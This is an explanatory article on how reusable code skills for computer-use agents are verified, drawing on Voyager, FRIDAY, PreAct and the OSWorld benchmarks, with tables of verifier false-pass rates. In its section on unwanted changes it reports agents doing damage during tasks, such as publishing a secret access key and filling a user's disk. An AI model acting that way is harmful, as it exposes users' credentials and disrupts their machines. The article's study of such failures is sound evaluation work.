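# Validating reusable code skills for agents that operate computers

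## What is a code skill, and what does validating one mean?

A code skill is a program that an AI agent has written or received and stores with a description so that it can reuse the program for similar tasks. A collection of these programs is called a skill library. The practice became known through Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and has since spread to computer-use agents, which operate an ordinary computer through its screen, mouse, keyboard, command line or program interfaces. Validating a skill means gathering evidence that it works as described, does so repeatedly, and has no other effects that matter, all of which is hard to establish on a computer that holds someone's files.

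### How a computer-use agent works

The language model inside such an agent controls the computer only through other software. The model receives an observation, usually a screenshot, and returns a request, such as to click at a point, type some text or run a command. The software carries out the request and sends back the result, and the model returns its next request. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, calls this cycle the "agent loop". Claude often requests several actions at a time. The software then has to run them in order and stop at the first failure, because each action tends to depend on the one before it. For example, typed text goes into whatever field the last click selected.

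The loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of another request, whether or not the task was completed correctly. OpenAI's guide tells developers to check the actual outcome instead of relying only on that answer.

The model can be wrong partly because it sees so little. *HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses s_t for the complete state of the computer at step t. The agent receives only o_t = (I_t, y_{t−1}), where I_t is the current screenshot and y_{t−1} is the text printed by the last command, if there was one. Some agents also read the accessibility tree, the structured list of windows, buttons and fields that an operating system offers to assistive software. Either way, the agent cannot see most of the disk or most of what is running. This is called partial observability, which means that what the agent can see does not determine what state the computer is in.

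Agents can operate a computer through simulated mouse and keyboard input, application interfaces, or commands and scripts. Mouse and keyboard input works with almost any application a person could use, but a simple job can take dozens of clicks, and one bad click can spoil the rest. Application interfaces are functions written for a particular program. The agent in *ComputerRL* (2025) has 103 of them, including 27 for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc. They save a lot of clicking, but someone has to build them for every application. Commands and scripts don't need this work, because the command line comes with the operating system and gives direct access to files, settings and batch jobs. It also provides more feedback than a picture. In *CUA-Master* (2026), a system that mixes clicks with commands, the agent receives the command's output, error messages and execution status. According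 to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), commands are poorly suited to tasks that depend on visual understanding or on services without programmable access.

Giving an agent a command line does not make it good at using one. When Chen and colleagues gave a small model a command line in addition to a mouse and keyboard, its success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, fell from 38.8% to 18.4%. After training on both interfaces, the model reached 53.6% in fewer than half the steps. Agents need to know which command to run and when, and a skill stores that knowledge for reuse.

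A code skill can still work through the screen. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write scripts that move the mouse and press keys, so that one call can include loops and conditions as well as clicks. Many stored programs work this way, and they depend on how a window looks as much as a human user does.

### The parts of a skill and its life cycle

A code skill has five parts. The agent reads the description to learn what the skill is for and when to use it. The parameters are the values that change from one use to the next. The program is the code that carries out the task. The precondition is what must be true before the program starts, and the postcondition is what must be true once it finishes.

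An invented skill, `export_and_archive`, shows all five parts. Its description is "export every spreadsheet in a folder to PDF and move the originals to an archive." Its parameters are the source folder and the archive folder. The precondition is that both folders exist, the source folder holds at least one spreadsheet, the account running the skill has permission to read and write in both folders, and the machine has an office application that can convert spreadsheets. The program lists the spreadsheets, runs the conversion command on each, and moves each original once its PDF exists. The postcondition is that, for every spreadsheet initially in the source folder, that folder now holds a readable PDF of the same name, the archive holds the unaltered original, and no other file has changed. A competent programmer would need perhaps twenty lines for this program, but it moves people's files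 from where they left them.

Researchers define skills in different ways. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R): a condition C under which it applies, a policy π that chooses the actions, a termination condition T, and a callable interface R with a name, parameters and return values. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses six parts, including the preconditions in the environment and the skill's intended effects. The difference between T and the intended effects matters for testing, because T becomes true when the skill has stopped, whether or not it succeeded. Only the intended effects, or postcondition, describe what the computer should look like afterwards.

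*PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes an agent that turns a successful run into a small program of screen checks and actions. One such program satisfies T and nothing else. It adds a contact to a phone's address book, with first name, last name and number as parameters, and checks the screen before each action. But the check for "first name has been entered" only looks for the field labelled "Last name", and the final state, "contact saved", has no pattern to look for on the screen. In Li's tests, one program for this task tapped through the whole form, pressed Save and reported success, but saved no contact because a stale field had kept the name blank.

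The cycle that such a program goes through has five steps, and PreAct is a convenient place to see them:

1. Writing. The agent solves a task the slow way, and a language model compiles the record of that run into a program.
2. Testing. The system resets the environment to a clean start and runs the new program there.
3. Admission, the decision to let the candidate into the library. PreAct admits a program only if it reached its last step without error and an independent evaluator found the task solved.
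4. Retrieval. A new task arrives, and the agent looks for a stored skill that fits.
5. Reuse. The program runs with new parameter values. If a screen check fails, the full agent takes over, and its fresh run can yield a replacement program.

Skill retrieval deserves more scrutiny than it gets. *CUA-Skill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 478 skills for Windows applications. Its search uses each skill's name and description, and a model then ranks the candidates, picks one and fills in its arguments. A correct program with a vague description can therefore be called for the wrong task, and testing the program alone would not reveal the problem.

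### Stored programs and written instructions

Developers often use "skill" to mean a text file of instructions, which a model reads and carries out afresh each time. Testing such a file also tests the model that reads it, so the test must be repeated for each new model. A stored program, by contrast, runs the same lines whichever model calls it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) presents this as the advantage of code, which is deterministic and so makes the workflow "consistent and repeatable". That holds for the paper's example, a script that reads the form fields out of a PDF, but not for every script. A script that clicks through a settings window also runs the same lines every time, but its results can vary because the screen can change between runs.

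The most prominent format, Agent Skills, mixes the two. Anthropic introduced it in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. A skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which contains a required name and description followed by free-text instructions. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. The agent loads the name and description of every skill at startup, a skill's instructions when it picks that skill, and the other files only when it needs them. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort skills by whether the main document is supported by text, code or both. They judge the mixed kind the most work to maintain, because the text, the code and the links between them have to stay consistent.

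Agent Skills' *Specification* has no field for a postcondition. An optional "compatibility" field of up to 500 characters can name required software or network access, which is about as close as the format comes to a precondition. The format's validation command checks only that the header of SKILL.md is well formed and that the name follows the rules, so a folder whose script deletes the wrong directory would still count as valid. This doesn't make it a bad format, because its purpose is to make skills portable.

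### Three claims behind one verdict

Suppose `export_and_archive` has run on a folder of twelve spreadsheets and a verifier has passed the run. A verifier is whatever judges a run, whether a script, a set of tests, a second model or a person. People might want to use that verdict to support three different claims.

**The skill worked on this run.** This means that the skill, started in this state with these arguments, left the computer as the postcondition requires. One run can settle this, provided that the verifier is sound and the start was clean. Li found that the evaluator's pass was not enough by itself, because it accepted programs whose actions had done nothing when the right result was left over from an earlier step. This is a false pass, a verdict of success on a run or skill that actually failed.

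**The skill will work across the inputs and machines it is meant for.** One run is only one sample of evidence for this claim. Badhe and colleagues define the aim of skill acquisition as finding the skill s that maximises E_{x∼C}[R(s, x)], subject to V(s) = 1. R(s, x) is the reward for running the skill from state x, and E averages it over the states in which the skill is supposed to apply. V is the yes-or-no check before admission, such as a set of unit tests or an analysis of the code. V is practical to compute, but a skill can pass it and still have a low average reward, which is what the user cares about.

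The gap between the two depends partly on the skill's parameters. In CUA-Skill, each argument has a declared domain of allowed values. Some domains are finite, like the entries of a menu, and a tester can try every value. The domains for file paths, text and numbers are open, so a tester can try only some of the values. This applies to both parameters of `export_and_archive`, which are file paths.

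**The skill does nothing else harmful.** A side effect is any change that a skill makes beyond the one asked for. The example's postcondition ends with "no other file has changed", but a verifier that only counts twelve PDFs and twelve archived originals does not check any other file. More successful runs would not help if each were checked by the same count. Evidence for this claim has to come from another source, such as the code itself, a record of everything the program changed, or limits on what it could change.

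Most checks done when a skill is admitted support the claim about one run but provide little evidence for the other two claims. PreAct's check is good by current standards, but Li acknowledges that a program that passes it can still fail on later parameter values. Badhe and colleagues rate simple tools and fixed workflows as verifiable before use, and skills as only partly verifiable.

### What reuse does to a mistake

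An agent that admits a faulty skill to its library will fail every time it retrieves that skill, quickly and with a report of success, whereas a failed attempt from scratch affects only one task. Li measured this by having an agent attempt the same tasks twice, the second time with the library it had built on the first pass, both with and without the admission check. The figures are average changes in the number of tasks solved from the first pass to the second.

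| Benchmark | Tasks | Check on | Check off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 6 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| WebArena (web) | 12 | −4.0 | −5.75 |

Without the check, practice made the agent worse on all three. On the desktop, it lost 2.4 tasks out of six. On the web, the agent got worse even with the check. The web tasks require a value from a page, and the check rejected about 83% of the candidate programs, which often left the agent with an empty library and, in that version, nothing to fall back on. The loss shrank to 1.0 once Li let the full agent step in when no program fitted.

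These benchmarks are tiny, and the set-up favors the check, because the same evaluator decided which skills to admit and scored the second pass, on the same tasks. Ordinary office computers have no such evaluator. The direction of the effect is still hard to dispute, since results were better with the check in 13 of 14 paired runs and tied in the other. A separate result also suggests that whether a library helps depends on which skills it contains. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark on which skills curated by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that agents had written for themselves lowered them by 1.3.

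Validation also takes time. PreAct's test of a new program added 162% to the time of the original solve on the phone and 217% on the desktop. If the task never recurs, the agent can't recover that time. A frequent task can recover it through faster runs. On the web benchmark, replaying a stored program was 8.5 to 13 times faster than solving the task from scratch.

In Jiang and colleagues' definition, a skill's policy may call another skill in place of a basic action. Much of the appeal is that small, reliable skills can be assembled into long workflows. However, the Windows skills that Chen and colleagues engineered at Microsoft succeeded 76.4% of the time overall, ranging from 50% for those that operate Amazon's site to 100% for those that operate Excel. If a workflow chains five skills that each succeed at the overall rate, and their failures are independent, it finishes without a failure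 about 26% of the time (0.764^5).

Real agents do better than this arithmetic when they notice a failure and try something else, but they can only do this for failures that somebody or something has flagged. After a false pass, the agent doesn't know that the skill failed, so it starts the next skill in the chain from a state that violates that skill's precondition.

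## How did agents first check the skills they wrote?

In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave an agent the goal of discovering as many different things as possible in Minecraft, a game in which players gather raw materials and craft them into better tools. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, chose the tasks. The researchers couldn't write a success check for each task because they didn't know in advance what GPT-4 would propose, so they had a second instance of GPT-4 judge whether the agent had succeeded. FRIDAY, an agent for Linux and macOS, adopted much of this design the following year.

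### How Voyager admitted a skill

For each task, GPT-4 wrote a JavaScript function using Mineflayer, a programming interface for controlling a Minecraft character. The function ran in the game, and GPT-4 received messages about progress and shortages, such as needing seven more iron ingots to make an iron chestplate. It also received error messages from the JavaScript interpreter when the code was invalid, such as when it tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft.

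A function can run without errors and still not do the task, so the second instance of GPT-4, the critic, judged whether the task was done. It received the task, some general advice on how to do it, and a text description of the character's state after the run, including inventory, equipment, health, hunger, position and nearby blocks. It returned its reasoning, a verdict of true or false and, if the task had failed, a suggestion for the next attempt. If the critic passed the function, the agent added it to the library with a description written by GPT-3.5, a cheaper model. Otherwise, the agent started another round of writing code. After four rounds without a pass, it dropped the task, though GPT-4 could propose it again later.

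The critic was given neither the function's code nor the state before the run, so it could check that the character now had the right things but not whether this function had obtained them. In the worked examples that Wang and colleagues gave the critic, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the character has killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar counts as proof that it has eaten. But the flesh could have come from a zombie killed before the run, and the character might never have been hungry. Smyth and Suglia (2025) had to work around this in *VoyagerVision*, an extension of Voyager that adds screenshots. They instructed the model that proposes tasks to ask for 11 logs, not seven, if a job needed 11 and the character already had four, because those four would count toward the total. Such leftovers still misled Li's evaluator three years after Voyager.

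Leftovers could also come from the agent's own failed attempts. Voyager's published pseudocode resets the environment only once, at the start. If the first version of a function gathered the wood and then crashed, the second version started with that wood.

One of the skills Wang and colleagues print from the library, `craftWoodenPlanks`, has a bug that a single run can miss. The function searches the inventory for a log and, if there is none, mines one. It then chooses the plank type based on the log found in that search. If the search found nothing, the function doesn't search again after mining, so it tries to craft planks of an undefined type and fails. The skill therefore works only if the character is already carrying a log, which was presumably the case on the run that got it admitted to the library. Wang and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to write functions that check for the items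 they need and collect whatever is missing, but the code it wrote here to do that doesn't work.

### How good was the check?

When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, the agent discovered 73% fewer different items, a bigger drop than from removing either the game's messages or the interpreter's errors. Without the critic, the agent went through all four rounds on every task because it couldn't tell when it had finished. The 73% therefore measures how much it helps to know when to stop and when to try again, not how often the critic was wrong. A critic that was wrong fairly often might still have been worth having.

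Wang and colleagues' example of a wrong verdict is a false fail. The critic did not recognise string, which spiders drop when they die, as proof that the character had beaten a spider. A false fail leads to extra rounds of code and perhaps the loss of a useful skill. A false pass is worse, because it puts a faulty function in the library. Wang and colleagues say that wrong verdicts happened occasionally but give no rate for either kind.

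Smyth and Suglia counted false passes, though for a different critic. Theirs used GPT-4o, a later model that can read images, to judge building tasks from a screenshot. It passed 20 of 50 attempts at five structures, and when the researchers checked the results themselves, 18 of those passes were correct. Both false passes were pyramids, out of only four pyramids the critic passed. The numbers are small, but it makes sense that the critic made errors on a three-tier structure, since a single screenshot can't show all of its sides.

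Wang and colleagues also tested whether the library was useful outside the world where the agent had built it. They put the character in a new world with an empty inventory and set the agent four tasks it had not seen before. Each task had three trials, with at most 50 rounds of prompting per trial. The table gives the number of successful trials, with the average number of rounds in brackets. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, solved none of these tasks without Voyager's library.

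| Task | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 3 of 3 (19) | 2 of 3 (36) | 1 of 3 (39) |
| Golden sword | 3 of 3 (18) | 3 of 3 (30) | 1 of 3 (30) |
| Lava bucket | 3 of 3 (21) | 3 of 3 (27) | 0 of 3 |
| Compass | 3 of 3 (18) | 3 of 3 (26) | 2 of 3 (30) |

Voyager's skill library mostly saved time. Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 trials without the library and in all 12 with it, but the library noticeably reduced the number of rounds it needed. Three trials per task is very few, since an agent that fails a task half the time will still pass all three one time in eight.

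These tests don't show how often a stored skill worked as described when it was reused. GPT-4 was writing and revising code throughout, with the most relevant stored skills in its prompt, so it could work around a faulty one. Wang and colleagues measured retrieval separately and found the right skill among the top five results 96.5% of the time, but they don't report a success rate for the skills themselves.

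### What the game supplied

Voyager's check worked as well as it did partly because of where it ran. Minecraft supplied five things that made the critic's job easier.

The game's state was available as text, so the critic could check whether the character had three logs from the game's own count, regardless of what the function printed. Some facts about a Minecraft world don't fit into such a summary, and Wang and colleagues avoided tasks that depended on them. Their instructions for proposing tasks exclude anything that needs "information beyond the player's status to verify", such as placing four torches or digging a hole of a given size. They also exclude all placing, building, planting and trading tasks. The critic therefore mostly faced tasks it had enough information to judge, and it needed Smyth and Suglia's screenshots to judge the others.

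The commands were high-level and stable. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 functions such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem` and `killMob`. One line of code could make the character find the nearest blocks, walk to them and collect them, so GPT-4 never had to find a button on a screen. MineDojo, which publishes Voyager's code, also has users run the version of Minecraft the researchers tested it on. A failure therefore usually meant a problem with the function's logic or the character's surroundings, and game updates could not break a skill that had already passed.

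Feedback was fast and specific. A game message with the name of the missing item made it fairly clear what to change in the next version of the code, so four rounds were often enough. The game server could also be paused while GPT-4 replied, using an add-on listed in *Fabric Mods Install*, a set of installation notes for the same version of Minecraft. This kept the game state from changing before the critic reached a verdict.

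MineDojo's instructions are to create a new single-player world, which the agent's character then joins, so there were no other users. If logs appeared in the inventory, one of the agent's own functions had put them there. The critic might credit the wrong function, but it didn't have to account for someone else doing or undoing the work.

Mistakes did no lasting harm. If the character died, it came back to life nearby with its inventory intact, so the agent could test new functions in the live world without rehearsing them first or limiting what they could try. The critic also didn't need to check for side effects. Its instructions don't mention them and tell it to count exceeding the task as a success, so a function meant to deliver three logs passes even if it cuts down far more trees than it needs. Wang and colleagues call the game "safe and harmless" and warn that using the method on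 physical robots would require additional safety constraints.

### FRIDAY brings the method to a real operating system

*OS-Copilot* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced FRIDAY, an agent for general tasks on Linux and macOS. FRIDAY writes its code skills, which the paper calls tools, in Python and runs them from the command line. For a job such as switching a Mac to dark mode, the agent first looks for a stored tool that fits. If none is close enough, GPT-4 writes a new one, which the agent saves to a file and runs. A critic, also a language model, then decides whether the job is done. If it isn't, the agent revises the tool and tries again, up to three attempts in total.

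FRIDAY's critic, unlike Voyager's, is supposed to compare the system's state before and after each run of a tool. Wu and colleagues say they collect comprehensive system information at both points, but the critic's prompt, which they print in full, suggests that it receives less. The prompt has fields for the task, the next task, the tool's code, its output and error messages, and the working directory's location and contents.

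A directory listing doesn't show whether dark mode is on. The tool that Wu and colleagues present for turning it on sends a command to the operating system and, if no error comes back, prints that the appearance "changed to dark mode successfully". Apart from the code itself, the critic's main evidence of success is then the tool's own message. The critic may not see errors either, because GPT-4 is instructed to handle exceptions inside the code and avoid raising them when it repairs a failed tool. This can be good practice, but if the repaired tool catches an error and prints nothing, the critic loses its best sign that something went wrong.

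FRIDAY adds a tool to its library only if the tool passes and the critic also scores it above 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The score measures how general the code is. Tools with the details of one task written into them get 4 or less. To reach 8, a tool has to accept different inputs and do well on criteria such as security, efficiency and error handling.

Voyager's critic judged only the current run, while FRIDAY's also judges whether the tool will work on other inputs. But it makes that judgment by reading the code. The tool has still run on only one task, and nobody has tried it with different arguments. A function like `craftWoodenPlanks` could score well for handling a missing log, even though it fails in that case.

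### The spreadsheet test

The best-known evidence for FRIDAY's method comes from 20 spreadsheet tasks. At first, the agent solved none of them. Wu and colleagues then had it invent 10 practice tasks on editing Excel files with openpyxl, a Python library, and work through them by trial and error. It built eight tools from this practice, for jobs such as sorting a sheet or inserting a line chart, and solved 60% of the 20 tasks with them. SheetCopilot, a specialised spreadsheet agent whose operations people had written and verified by hand, solved 55%.

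FRIDAY completed 12 of the 20 tasks (60%) and SheetCopilot completed 11 (55%), a difference of one task. Even if the 20 tasks were a random sample of spreadsheet work, the 95% confidence interval for FRIDAY's true success rate would run from about 39% to 78%.

The rise from zero is far too large to be luck, but it's unclear how much of it came from the tools. Before practice, FRIDAY tended to use the Python libraries pandas and matplotlib, and failed with them. The practice tasks steered it to another library, openpyxl. A sentence in the prompt telling it to use openpyxl might have produced some of the same gain, and Wu and colleagues report no run that separates the effect of the tools from the effect of switching libraries.

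FRIDAY's results on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general AI assistants, suggest a much smaller benefit from learning. The agent built nine tools while practising on a separate set of questions. Learning raised its score on the easiest level of the test from 36.56% to 40.86%, or four more questions out of 93, but made no difference on the hardest level.

Both tests score the whole agent, and a tool can help the agent succeed without doing quite what its name suggests. For example, one of the eight spreadsheet tools, `create_pivot_table`, creates a "simulated" pivot table, according to its description. A real pivot table lets the user regroup the data in Excel, but the simulated kind is presumably a fixed summary. That may be fine for a report but useless to someone who wants to explore the numbers.

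Voyager and FRIDAY are early systems that ran on GPT-4 models from 2023 and could not read the screen, so their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. Checks have also changed since then. PreAct's clean start is one example, and some later agents write tests for their own skills, which the section on testing covers. The conditions on the computer itself have changed much less.

### What a real computer took away

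A Python program on Linux returns its output and errors as quickly as a JavaScript function did in Minecraft, but the messages give less information about whether the program achieved its goal. For example, Minecraft reports when the character is two planks short, whereas a command that moves a file to the wrong folder usually prints no message.

FRIDAY's tools can't rely on a stable set of commands, because they depend on whatever libraries, applications and system commands the machine has. The dark-mode tool uses AppleScript, so it can't run on Linux. The agent gets the system version when it writes a tool, but a later update can still break the tool, a form of drift discussed in a later section. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that FRIDAY can't handle closed-source applications, which may have no programming interface.

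A computer in normal use also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. Its owner may save a file, or a backup may run, between the before and after states, and no add-on pauses this activity while the critic evaluates the skill. Comparing the two states therefore shows that something changed, but not what caused it.

Mistakes can also do lasting harm. FRIDAY runs each new tool directly on the operating system, including versions that fail and tools it writes for practice. One of its eight spreadsheet tools deletes a sheet by name. Extra logs are harmless in Minecraft, but a tool that deletes two sheets when the user wanted to delete one destroys the user's work. FRIDAY's critic includes security as one factor in the score for generality. Wu and colleagues write that such systems must be safe to deploy, and that research on making them safe has barely begun.

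The inventory is the hardest thing to replace, because no short text lists everything that matters on a computer. Wu and colleagues concede that comparing two system states, whether by fixed rules or with a language model, is hard to scale and can be inaccurate. Suppose FRIDAY's critic had to judge `export_and_archive`, the skill that converts spreadsheets to PDF and moves the originals to an archive, with the source folder as the working directory. The listing would show twelve new PDFs and no spreadsheets, whether the skill had archived the originals or deleted them.

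## How can a check tell whether a skill worked when the agent sees only part of the computer?

Suppose `export_and_archive` has just run on a folder of twelve spreadsheets. The screen shows twelve PDFs and the message "12 files exported". But `march.xlsx` failed to convert, and the skill counted an old `march.pdf` in the folder as its own output. The office application also saved `june.xlsx` over itself before exporting it, and dropped a chart it couldn't handle. The archive now holds twelve files with the right names, but its copy of `june.xlsx` differs from the original.

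Let s be the complete state of the computer after a run, and let o = O(s) be the part of it that the verifier receives, such as the pixels on the screen. Let s₁ be the state after a correct run and s₂ the state just described. If O is a final screenshot, O(s₁) = O(s₂), so a verifier that uses only o has the same input in both cases. If it passes that input with probability p, it wrongly passes the bad run with probability p and wrongly fails the good run with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1 for any p. A more capable model may change p, but only a different O can reduce the sum.

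A test of a judge can hide this problem if it counts only how many faulty runs the judge flags. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted faults into them. Four types of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A language model that received only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because its input was the same. When told to check each step of the run, the same model flagged every fault of the four types and none of 100 correct runs. A real desktop doesn't provide a complete record of each step, so a perfect score there is unlikely.

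### What each kind of evidence shows

Each source of evidence about a run is a different O. The last column of the table shows what each source would reveal about the two faults in the example.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | Faults it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | What is on the screen at one moment | Files, settings and anything out of view | Neither |
| Accessibility tree | Names and values of windows, buttons and fields | File contents, and controls the application doesn't label | Neither |
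| Exit code, the number a program returns when it ends | Whether the program reported an error | Errors it ignored, and wrong results without an error | Neither, if the script ignores the failed conversion |
| File contents and hashes | The exact data on the disk | Unsaved work, and which program wrote the data | Both, with hashes from before the run |
| Application state | Open documents, settings and history | Changes outside the application | Neither, once the documents are closed |
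| System-call log, a record of programs' requests to the operating system | Which program wrote, moved or deleted which file | Whether the content is correct | Both, if someone knows what to look for |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If the archived `june.xlsx` has a different hash from the one recorded before the run, the file has changed. If `march.pdf` has the same hash as before, the skill never replaced it. A new hash wouldn't prove that the export was right, because PDFs usually contain their creation time, so even two exports of the same spreadsheet tend to differ. To check that, the verifier would have to extract the PDF's text and compare it with the spreadsheet. The verifier also needs the earlier hashes, which nobody can collect after the run.

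Application state matters most for settings and open documents. In *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote checkers for 33 desktop applications. Each checker reads the application through the most reliable route available, such as a browser's debugging interface, LibreOffice's programming interface, a database of user settings or the saved file. A checker can detect whether two words are in one spreadsheet cell or in neighbouring cells, even though the two cases may look almost identical in a screenshot.

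Some results exist mainly on the screen. Wei and colleagues give the example of an arrow in the diagram editor Draw.io, where a checker can confirm that the arrow exists but may not be able to tell whether it visibly connects the right two boxes. They excluded 17 generated tasks from their benchmark because code couldn't fully check the results. *StatePortal* (2026), a system for testing interactive software, adds a visual check to the programmatic one. A run must still pass the programmatic check, so it fails if the underlying state is wrong, even if the screen looks right.

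A verifier can also gather evidence in stages. The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the actions, then looks at earlier screenshots, and queries files and settings only if the images don't show whether the task succeeded. This saves time, but the verifier has to recognise that it needs to look further, and nothing on the screen in the example suggests that it should.

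*Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) reports a case in which a judge stopped checking too early. The task was to put the VLC video player into fullscreen mode. The judge saw playback controls in the screenshot, concluded that the player was still in a window, and failed the run without querying the window's size. In another case, the judge passed a run in which the agent under test had found the right group of safety settings in Chrome but chosen the wrong level of protection.

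### Unsaved, unsynchronised and remote changes

Text that a skill types into a document exists only in the application's memory until the application saves it. A hash of the file doesn't cover this unsaved text, and a screenshot of the document may look the same before and after saving. Wei and colleagues have their test software attempt to save the work before checking it. This lets the checker read the result, but a skill that never saves could pass the check and then lose the user's work in normal use.

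Background synchronisation creates a similar problem. Many people keep documents in a folder that a cloud service copies to its servers. The local files can be correct while the upload is still pending, and a conflict with a colleague's edit may appear only minutes later. A check that runs immediately after the skill finishes can't detect that conflict.

Remote state is even harder to check because the evidence is on someone else's computer. An email in the "Sent" folder may not have reached its recipient. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, hosts its own versions of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, so its evaluator can read each site's state directly after a run. A user's real bank is unlikely to give an agent that access. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that benchmark checkers often have privileges a deployed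 verifier may lack. A check that is accurate on a benchmark may therefore be impossible on a user's machine.

### Why unwanted changes are harder to check

In the example, the change the user wants involves 24 files. The condition that no other file has changed covers every other file on the machine. A stricter condition would also cover settings, running programs and data sent over the network.

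A verifier could hash every file on the disk before and after the run. Comparing the hashes would reveal a spreadsheet that the skill had damaged elsewhere on the disk, but it would also reveal new logs, caches, search indexes and whatever the user's other programs wrote in the meantime. Someone would have to list which changes to ignore so that good runs don't fail, but a list that is too long would let real damage pass.

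Researchers mostly check for specific harms that they can name in advance. *OSWorld 2.0* has eight such checks for a subset of its tasks. They cover leaked passwords, damaged documents, excessive disk use, leftover processes and several kinds of weakened security. One agent published a software project with a secret access key still in one of its files. Another, with about 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. These checks are separate from the completion score, so a run that does damage can still be scored as complete.

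*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method, in which a verifier reviews the whole run for anything the user didn't ask for, such as a warranty added to a shopping cart. It can detect harms that nobody listed beforehand, but only if they appear in the recorded actions or screenshots. Those probably wouldn't show that the chart is missing from `june.xlsx`.

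### How OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 score a run

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each task in the original OSWorld (Xie et al., 2024) as an instruction, a saved snapshot of a virtual machine and a script that inspects the machine after the run. Every attempt starts from the same snapshot, so leftovers from an earlier attempt can't count as success. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that the score depends on the final state, regardless of how the agent got there.

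A script can separate s₁ from s₂ if its author thought to make it read the right files, but it can also reject a good result that its author didn't expect. Researchers later released a repaired set of tasks and checkers, OSWorld-Verified, which still contains errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 57 runs that OSWorld-Verified had scored as failures. In eight of them the agent had succeeded, and in two the task was broken. One of the broken tasks asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. Together, these ten errors made up 17.5% of the audited runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 29%.

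Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit doesn't measure how often the scripts pass bad runs, which is the more damaging error for a skill library.

Testing the checking scripts themselves can improve them. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 fairly simple tasks and compared each checker's verdict with a language model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checker was at fault in 76 of them. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of those. On a separate set of 120 runs, the checkers' agreement with human reviewers rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. Because this method relies on disagreements to find errors, it would miss any that the checker and the model share, such as both accepting the old `march.pdf`.

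*OSWorld 2.0*, published in June 2026, has 108 much longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its scripts check the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. Suppose r_i is the share of the available points that an agent earns on task i, and N is the number of tasks. As *RSIAgent* (2026) writes them out, the two overall scores are:

- Partial = 100 × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N
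- Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with r_i = 1) / N

In the June results, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 21.2% and 53.3% for its largest model. Such small differences mean little unless both results come from the same release, because XLANG Lab keeps correcting tasks and software. *RSIAgent*, for example, used an August release and only the 82 tasks that can run offline.

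Suppose `export_and_archive` has 24 equally weighted checkpoints, one for each correct PDF and one for each unaltered original. The bad run passes 22, so its partial score is 92% but its binary score is zero. Partial credit is useful for measuring progress, but a skill that loses a chart shouldn't enter the library just because it handled the other files correctly. If the checkpoints test only file names, the same run passes all 24 and both scores are 100%.

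XLANG Lab tried to find such loopholes before releasing the benchmark. Coding agents wrote tests for the scoring rules, two people completed each task independently, and several AI agents attempted it. In a task that asked for the shortest walking route, for example, a checker that looked only at the places along the way would also have accepted a driving route.

Language models decide only 11.53% of the points in *OSWorld 2.0*, by answering narrow yes-or-no questions. On sample states from 20 tasks, the four models tested agreed with human labels on 93.0% to 98.5% of these questions, though judging an entire run is harder.

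### How often model judges pass a failed run

Wei and colleagues compared their checkers with a language model that could look through the record of a run and request more screenshots. The checkers matched the human verdict on 113 of 120 runs, and the model matched it on 95. Both used the same list of requirements, so the difference came largely from what each could observe. These figures don't separate false passes from false fails.

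Rosset and colleagues measured how often three judges wrongly passed or failed recorded runs, but only for web tasks. They used two sets of runs, one of 140 and the other of 106. The first judge, WebVoyager, is unrelated to Voyager, the Minecraft agent. In the table, the false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that a judge passed, and the false-fail rate is the share of successful runs that it failed, with human labels determining which runs succeeded.

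| Judge and model | False passes, set 1 | False fails, set 1 | False passes, set 2 | False fails, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

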